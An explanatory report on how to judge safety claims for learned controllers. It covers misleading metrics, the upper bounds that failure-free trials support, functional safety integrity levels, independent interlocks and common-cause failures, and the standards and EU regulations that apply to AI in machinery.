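An accurate relative reduction can make a system sound safer than it is. On MetaDrive Hard, the catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, a relative reduction of 39%, but the car still has a catastrophe in almost one episode in five. At ten trips a day, that is about two catastrophes a day instead of three. Whether the car is safe enough to ride in depends on the remaining rate, although the relative reduction is useful for deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing.

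The share of tasks that a method passes has a different problem, because it counts a narrow failure the same as a large one. At the middle level of CRAX, PPO with a PID multiplier passed four of the eight tasks, and its costs on the other four were between 25.2 and 26.5, against a budget of 25. PPOSauté, which gives the policy its remaining budget as an input, passed two, and its costs on the other six were between 61 and 280. Some methods are designed to bring their cost close to the budget, so whether they land at 24.9 or 25.1 is partly luck.

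Averages can also hide the worst runs. Agarwal and colleagues recommended the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the results and averages the rest. This is sensible for reward, because one lucky run can distort an ordinary mean, but it can remove the unsafe runs from a safety comparison. If two of ten policies crash in every episode and the other eight never crash, 80% of episodes are safe, but the interquartile mean safety rate can be 100%.

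Yun and colleagues publish both the interquartile mean and the total, so readers can see the difference. On the quadrotor task, 83.3% of CPO's episodes were safe by the interquartile mean and 70.0% in total. For the policy trained with a high penalty, the figures were 100% and 99.9%. The paper also reports the worst violation, which is more useful to a quadrotor's owner than either average. It was 2.4 metres for CPO and 4 millimetres for the high-penalty policy.

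### What a fair comparison needs

Some of the advice from 2017 and 2021 has become normal practice. Ray and colleagues used three seeds for Safety Gym in 2019. In 2026, Tomilin and colleagues and Yun and colleagues each used ten seeds and reported 95% intervals. Yun and colleagues also tested each trained policy in 1,000 episodes. But adoption is uneven. CRAX used three seeds in its search for better settings, although the same paper shows how misleading three seeds can be, and many results from 2025 and 2026 are still based on five.

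Stenger and colleagues give advice on benchmarking Bayesian optimisation, most of which applies equally to reinforcement learning. They recommend testing on several different problems, because a single problem may happen to match a method's assumptions. Every method should use the same seeds and, in Bayesian optimisation, start from the same initial trials, because otherwise one method may win by starting with better data.

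They also recommend simple baselines, at minimum *Sobol sampling*, which spreads trials evenly over the permitted range without using earlier results. If an elaborate search can't beat that, the problem was too easy or the search isn't working. Competing methods should get as much tuning as the new one, and a paper should test the new method with parts removed to find out which parts help.

They recommend reporting the median and the *interquartile range*, which contains the middle half of the runs, because a few very bad runs can dominate a mean. When two methods share seeds, a *paired test* can compare them seed by seed. They suggest the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the per-seed differences by size and checks whether the large ones mostly favour the same method. With more than two methods, the test needs a correction for the number of comparisons.

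Pairing runs by seed helps most when the shared seed makes them alike. In Bayesian optimisation, it can give both methods identical first trials, but in reinforcement learning, runs of two algorithms with the same seed soon diverge. On MetaDrive Hard, seed 789 gave the ordinary method its best result and the CLIP method its worst.

Stenger and colleagues demonstrate their advice by tuning four parameters of a controller that swings a pole upright on a cart. They ran three acquisition functions and Sobol sampling for 40 trials each, with 20 seeds. The median final costs were 4,310, 4,321 and 4,357 for the acquisition functions and 4,647 for Sobol sampling. The best acquisition function was significantly better than Sobol sampling but not than the other two. In their table, they print 4,310 in bold as the best result but underline the results that are not significantly worse, so readers can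 see that the bold result is not a clear win.

Finally, they recommend looking at the trajectories, the recordings of what the plant did during a trial. A single cost value can look good even when the controller does something absurd, such as repeatedly reversing the pump at full power, as happened in the simplified tank.

This advice is mainly about performance, and assessing safety requires more. A median hides rare failures even more than a mean does. If a method destroys the machine in 8 out of 20 runs, its median cost can still be excellent. Stenger and colleagues mention that the number of violations can be informative when there are limits. A paper that claims to improve safety should report that number and the worst violation in its main table. Even if there were no violations in the tests, the true failure rate may be above zero.

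### Questions to ask about a safety comparison

- Does the paper count violations during training, or only those of the finished policy?
- How many training runs are behind each figure, and do the intervals reflect differences between runs or only between episodes?
- What rule decided which checkpoint to report, and did anyone test that checkpoint again on fresh episodes?
- Did the rivals get the same tuning effort, the same number of updates and the same seeds?
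- Would an algorithm that ignores safety have passed the test too?
- Did the method have information that it would lack on a real plant, such as the right length scale or the exact equations?
- How much of its task did the safe policy complete?
- What failure rate remains, and how bad was the worst run?

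## How much a record without failures proves

Ten flights without a crash were weak evidence that the method used on Holzapfel and colleagues' quadcopter was safe, because a much less safe method could also have avoided a crash by luck. The same reasoning applies to any number of trials and shows which failure rates a record without failures can rule out.

### Three divided by the number of trials

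Suppose every trial has the same probability p of failing, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the failure rate is above this value, the chance of n trials without a failure is less than 5%. Statisticians call the value a *95% upper bound*. It is roughly 3/n unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

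| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 3 | 63% | – |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The bound is an upper confidence limit, not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be zero. Twenty trials without a failure could come from a machine that never fails, but a machine that fails in 14% of trials would also produce such a record about 5% of the time.

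One failure raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If engineers then change the controller to remove the cause, the count should normally restart at zero, because the earlier trials tested a different controller.

The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. Berkenkamp and colleagues' first quadrotor search had 30 trials and no violation. Each trial used different gains, so the 9.5% bound that 30 repeats of the same trial would give does not apply. For estimating how often such a search goes wrong, the whole search is a single clean trial, and the bound is 95%. Sukhija and colleagues' three clean searches on a robot arm lower it to 63%. These searches also have a safety theorem behind them, and their clean record adds very little to that evidence.

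### Episodes that share a policy or a simulator

Yun and colleagues' safety filter had no violations in 10,000 simulated episodes per task, 1,000 for each of ten training runs. The formula gives a bound of 0.03% for 10,000 trials, but this bound holds only if the episodes are independent evidence for the claim in question.

For a claim about one of the ten trained policies, only that policy's 1,000 episodes count, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. For the training method, the sample size is ten, because someone who trains an eleventh policy wants to know how often training produces a dangerous one. Ten good policies are compatible with a rate of up to 26%, even if each is run for a million episodes.

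Simulated episodes alone give no bound on a real plant's failure rate, because they all share the simulator's errors. In the simplified tank example, the controller with K = 1 would have passed ten million episodes in a simulator that omitted the delay and still failed on the real tank.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, makes the same point about statistical evaluation, whose key assumption is that the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in operation. (The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition.) The report recommends physical tests to check the simulator, and mentions that the effect of hardware delays on feedback loops is hard to simulate.

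Simulation is still the best way to test rare events. TR 5469 suggests including severe but unlikely events more often than they occur in practice. Suppose a strong gust hits a drone on one flight in 1,000. A test of 3,000 ordinary flights contains about three gusts, which provide almost no evidence of how the drone copes with them. If all 3,000 simulated flights include a gust and none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate in gusts is 0.1%, so gusts cause a failure on at most about one flight in a million. This result depends on a realistic gust model and a good estimate of how often gusts occur.

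### Five hundred machines

A risk that looks small for one machine may be large for a manufacturer. Suppose each tuning run has a 1% chance of a violation, the level Fiedler and colleagues allowed in their tests of safe Bayesian optimisation. A manufacturer that tunes 500 machines should then expect five runs with a violation. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

To keep the chance of any violation below 5%, the manufacturer would need a violation probability of about 0.01% per run. Without other evidence, it would need around 29,000 runs with no violations to support that figure.

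The expected number of five bad runs holds whether or not the runs are independent, but the 99.3% chance of at least one assumes independence. Suppose all 500 machines use the same length scale, there is a 1% chance that it is badly wrong, and a wrong value causes a violation on every machine. The manufacturer then has a 99% chance of no bad runs and a 1% chance of 500. Tuning a few machines first would reveal such a shared mistake immediately. It would probably miss an independent 1% risk, because ten machines would have only about a 10% chance of showing any violation.

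### What functional safety engineering asks for

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on protective systems, such as an automatic shut-off valve, working correctly. The general standard is IEC 61508, published by the IEC, the international body for electrical standards. It grades the safety functions these systems perform by *safety integrity level*, or SIL, from 1 to 4, and sets separate targets for functions that rarely have to act and for those in frequent or continuous use. For functions in continuous use, the target is a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour.

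A record of n hours without failures gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the hourly failure rate. The last two columns show how long such a record must be to support the upper end of each band.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed | Machine-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 |
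| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 |

These targets apply to a learned controller if nothing else would prevent its mistakes from causing an accident. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that the rate of dangerous failures in continuous operation is the same as the rate of hazardous events.

The target also applies to the whole chain of components. Engineers add the rates of all the parts, according to Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*. If a sensor has a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, a computer 1 × 10⁻⁷ and a valve 8 × 10⁻⁷, each is below the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶, but their total of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ is above it.

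The evidence from existing plants falls far short of these figures. Yokogawa's learned controller ran the Japanese distillation column for 35 days, or 840 hours. Even if nothing dangerous happened in that time, the run supports only a rate below one dangerous failure per 280 hours.

A fleet of a thousand machines could reach 342 machine-years in about four months, but none of them would have run long enough to fail from long-term wear. An update can also make the record out of date. TR 5469 warns that continuously improving a learned model undermines its safety testing, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

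Conventional safety systems rarely depend on such long tests. Engineers calculate the rate of random hardware failures from data on the parts, and limit design errors by developing and checking the software against a written specification. For a neural network, the training data largely take the place of that specification. TR 5469 adds that the effects of different training data are hard to separate, so examples that teach a network to avoid one hazard may change how it responds to another. The usual alternative to long tests is therefore weaker for a learned controller than for ordinary software.

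### An independent protection layer

The usual answer is to leave the final protection to something simpler. In a tank, a float switch near the top can cut the pump's power whatever the controller commands. Process engineers call this an *independent protection layer*. Every time the controller lets the water rise to the switch, it places a *demand* on the layer, and an accident happens only if the layer fails to respond:

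accident rate = demand rate × probability that the layer fails on demand.

Suppose the learned controller makes 0.01 dangerous demands per hour, about one every four days, and the interlock fails once in 1,000 demands. The accident rate is then 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per hour, or one accident in 100,000 hours.

The interlock greatly reduces how reliable the learned controller has to be. If the target is one accident in a million hours, a controller without an interlock needs 3 million clean hours of testing. With the interlock, the controller may make up to one dangerous demand per 1,000 hours, and 3,000 clean hours are enough to support that rate. One machine can complete them in 125 days.

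Testing also becomes safer, because a demand on the interlock usually ends in a shutdown rather than an accident, as at the Swiss proton accelerator. Engineers can log every shutdown and estimate the demand rate directly, which they could not reasonably do with accidents. They can also test the interlock deliberately, and about 3,000 successful tests support a failure probability of one in 1,000.

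The simple multiplication assumes that the interlock has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing at each demand, as with a valve that occasionally sticks. An interlock can also break and stay broken without anyone noticing. At 0.01 demands per hour, the next demand comes after 100 hours on average and causes an accident if the interlock is still broken. The accident rate is then close to the rate at which the interlock breaks, unless frequent checks find the fault first. This is why the standard treats frequent demands differently. According to the industrial sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, the low-demand targets apply only up to one demand per year, and the learned controller in this example makes about 88.

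Training can also raise the demand rate. If the reward has no penalty for a shutdown and the tank performs best when nearly full, the policy may learn to keep the level just below the switch and trip it often. Engineers therefore need to measure the demand rate of the finished controller, and again after each update.

### Failures that reach both layers

The multiplication is correct only if the interlock's failures are independent of the controller's. Suppose the interlock uses the controller's level sensor instead of its own float switch. If the sensor reads too low, the controller overfills the tank and the interlock does not trip.

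If a faulty sensor causes 2% of the dangerous demands, and the interlock fails on all of those, its overall failure probability rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. The accident rate becomes 0.00021 per hour, 21 times the calculated figure. Making the interlock's valve more reliable would hardly help, because nearly all the accidents come from the shared sensor.

Independence matters even more when a calculation multiplies the failure probabilities of several protective layers. ABB, an engineering company, gives the example of a distillation column that could rupture and catch fire after losing its cooling water, which has a likelihood of 0.1 per year. Several layers, including a pressure relief valve, reduce the likelihood of a fire to 10⁻⁷ per year, and an added safety function that fails once in 100 demands reduces it to 10⁻⁹. Nobody could check a rate of once in a billion years by observation.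 If a single cause disabled all the layers in just one of every 10,000 losses of cooling water, the true rate would be at least 10⁻⁵ per year, which is 10,000 times the calculated rate.

IEC 61511, the IEC's standard for process plants, has separate clauses on counting the ordinary control system as a protection layer and on failures that several layers share. A learned controller that causes a demand cannot count as a layer against that demand. A software safety filter that uses the policy's sensors and computer has the same weakness as the shared level sensor.

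A second neural network may not be independent of the first, since both may fail in conditions missing from their training data. TR 5469 recommends varying the teams, training data, sensors and hardware behind redundant systems. It also allows a monitor that uses AI, provided the designers can justify how independent it is.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

IEC 61508 predates most of this technology, and TR 5469 notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid the use of AI. As a technical report it offers guidance rather than binding requirements. It includes an example of a scheme that classifies AI by its role:

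- Level A: the AI is part of the safety-related system.
- Level B: engineers use the AI only while developing that system.
- Level C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- Level D: the AI cannot affect the safety function, because the design keeps them sufficiently separate.

The scheme allows learning during operation only at level D. Deep learning models at levels A to C often need methods beyond the existing standards, and for some AI technology no adequate methods are known.

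The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. A learned controller behind an interlock fits that level if its policy was trained in advance. A Bayesian optimiser that keeps tuning a machine in service would need to reach level D, so its trials must not affect the safety function at all. An interlock that meets the accident target even under constant demands would arguably satisfy that requirement.

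TR 5469 warns against letting a reinforcement learning system explore at random while it is still connected to a dangerous process. It also acknowledges that a learned policy is hard to test because engineers often have no reliable way to say what the correct action would have been. One solution it suggests, the same approach as the float switch, is to redesign the system so that the learned part no longer controls the risk, which moves it to level C.

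A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, says the reason for the project is that existing general standards don't fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard for industry to adopt. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, part 1 will contain requirements, including some for conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system. Part 3 will contain examples. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a page from ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists part 3 as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026.

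### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there is no transition period during which manufacturers can choose between it and the old directive. The regulation excludes road vehicles and machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories. The second exclusion probably covers many of the pendulums and robot arms in published experiments.

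The Machinery Regulation requires the control systems of the machines it covers to prevent any change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation. This applies whether the machine or an operator makes the change, and it includes changes made during a learning phase. A manufacturer that uses Bayesian optimisation to tune machines in service must therefore ensure that no setting the optimiser can choose is hazardous, by restricting the range or adding protection. Unlike SafeOpt's theorem, the Regulation doesn't allow a small probability of hazardous settings, although a general clause accepts that the state of the art may not let manufacturers meet every objective fully.

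Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that an outside body has to assess the self-evolving part if it uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A learned system that decides when to cut the power would seem to need this assessment, but not a learned controller that only runs the pump, with a conventional float switch as protection.

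The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Read literally, the term suggests a system that keeps learning in use. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it also covers models that stopped learning before sale, because their behaviour evolved during training. This broader reading would bring certifiers such as Intertek more work, but a frozen network can be as hard to check as one that is still learning.

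Several industry associations asked the European Commission to postpone the outside assessments until at least 24 months after its official guide had settled the topic. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems have not yet started to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

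| AI system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as safety components in electricity, gas, heating and water supply | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union will now add equivalents of the AI Act's technical requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead of applying the Act's requirements to machines directly. The Commission must write them so that they apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers must meet the Machinery Regulation's own requirements from January 2027, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under that regulation.

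The July amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. An introductory recital excludes AI intended solely for performance optimisation or automation, which describes most learned controllers in this field. However, the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. A learned controller that could burst a pipe by itself might still qualify. The manufacturer would have a stronger case for excluding it if an independent interlock prevented the burst.
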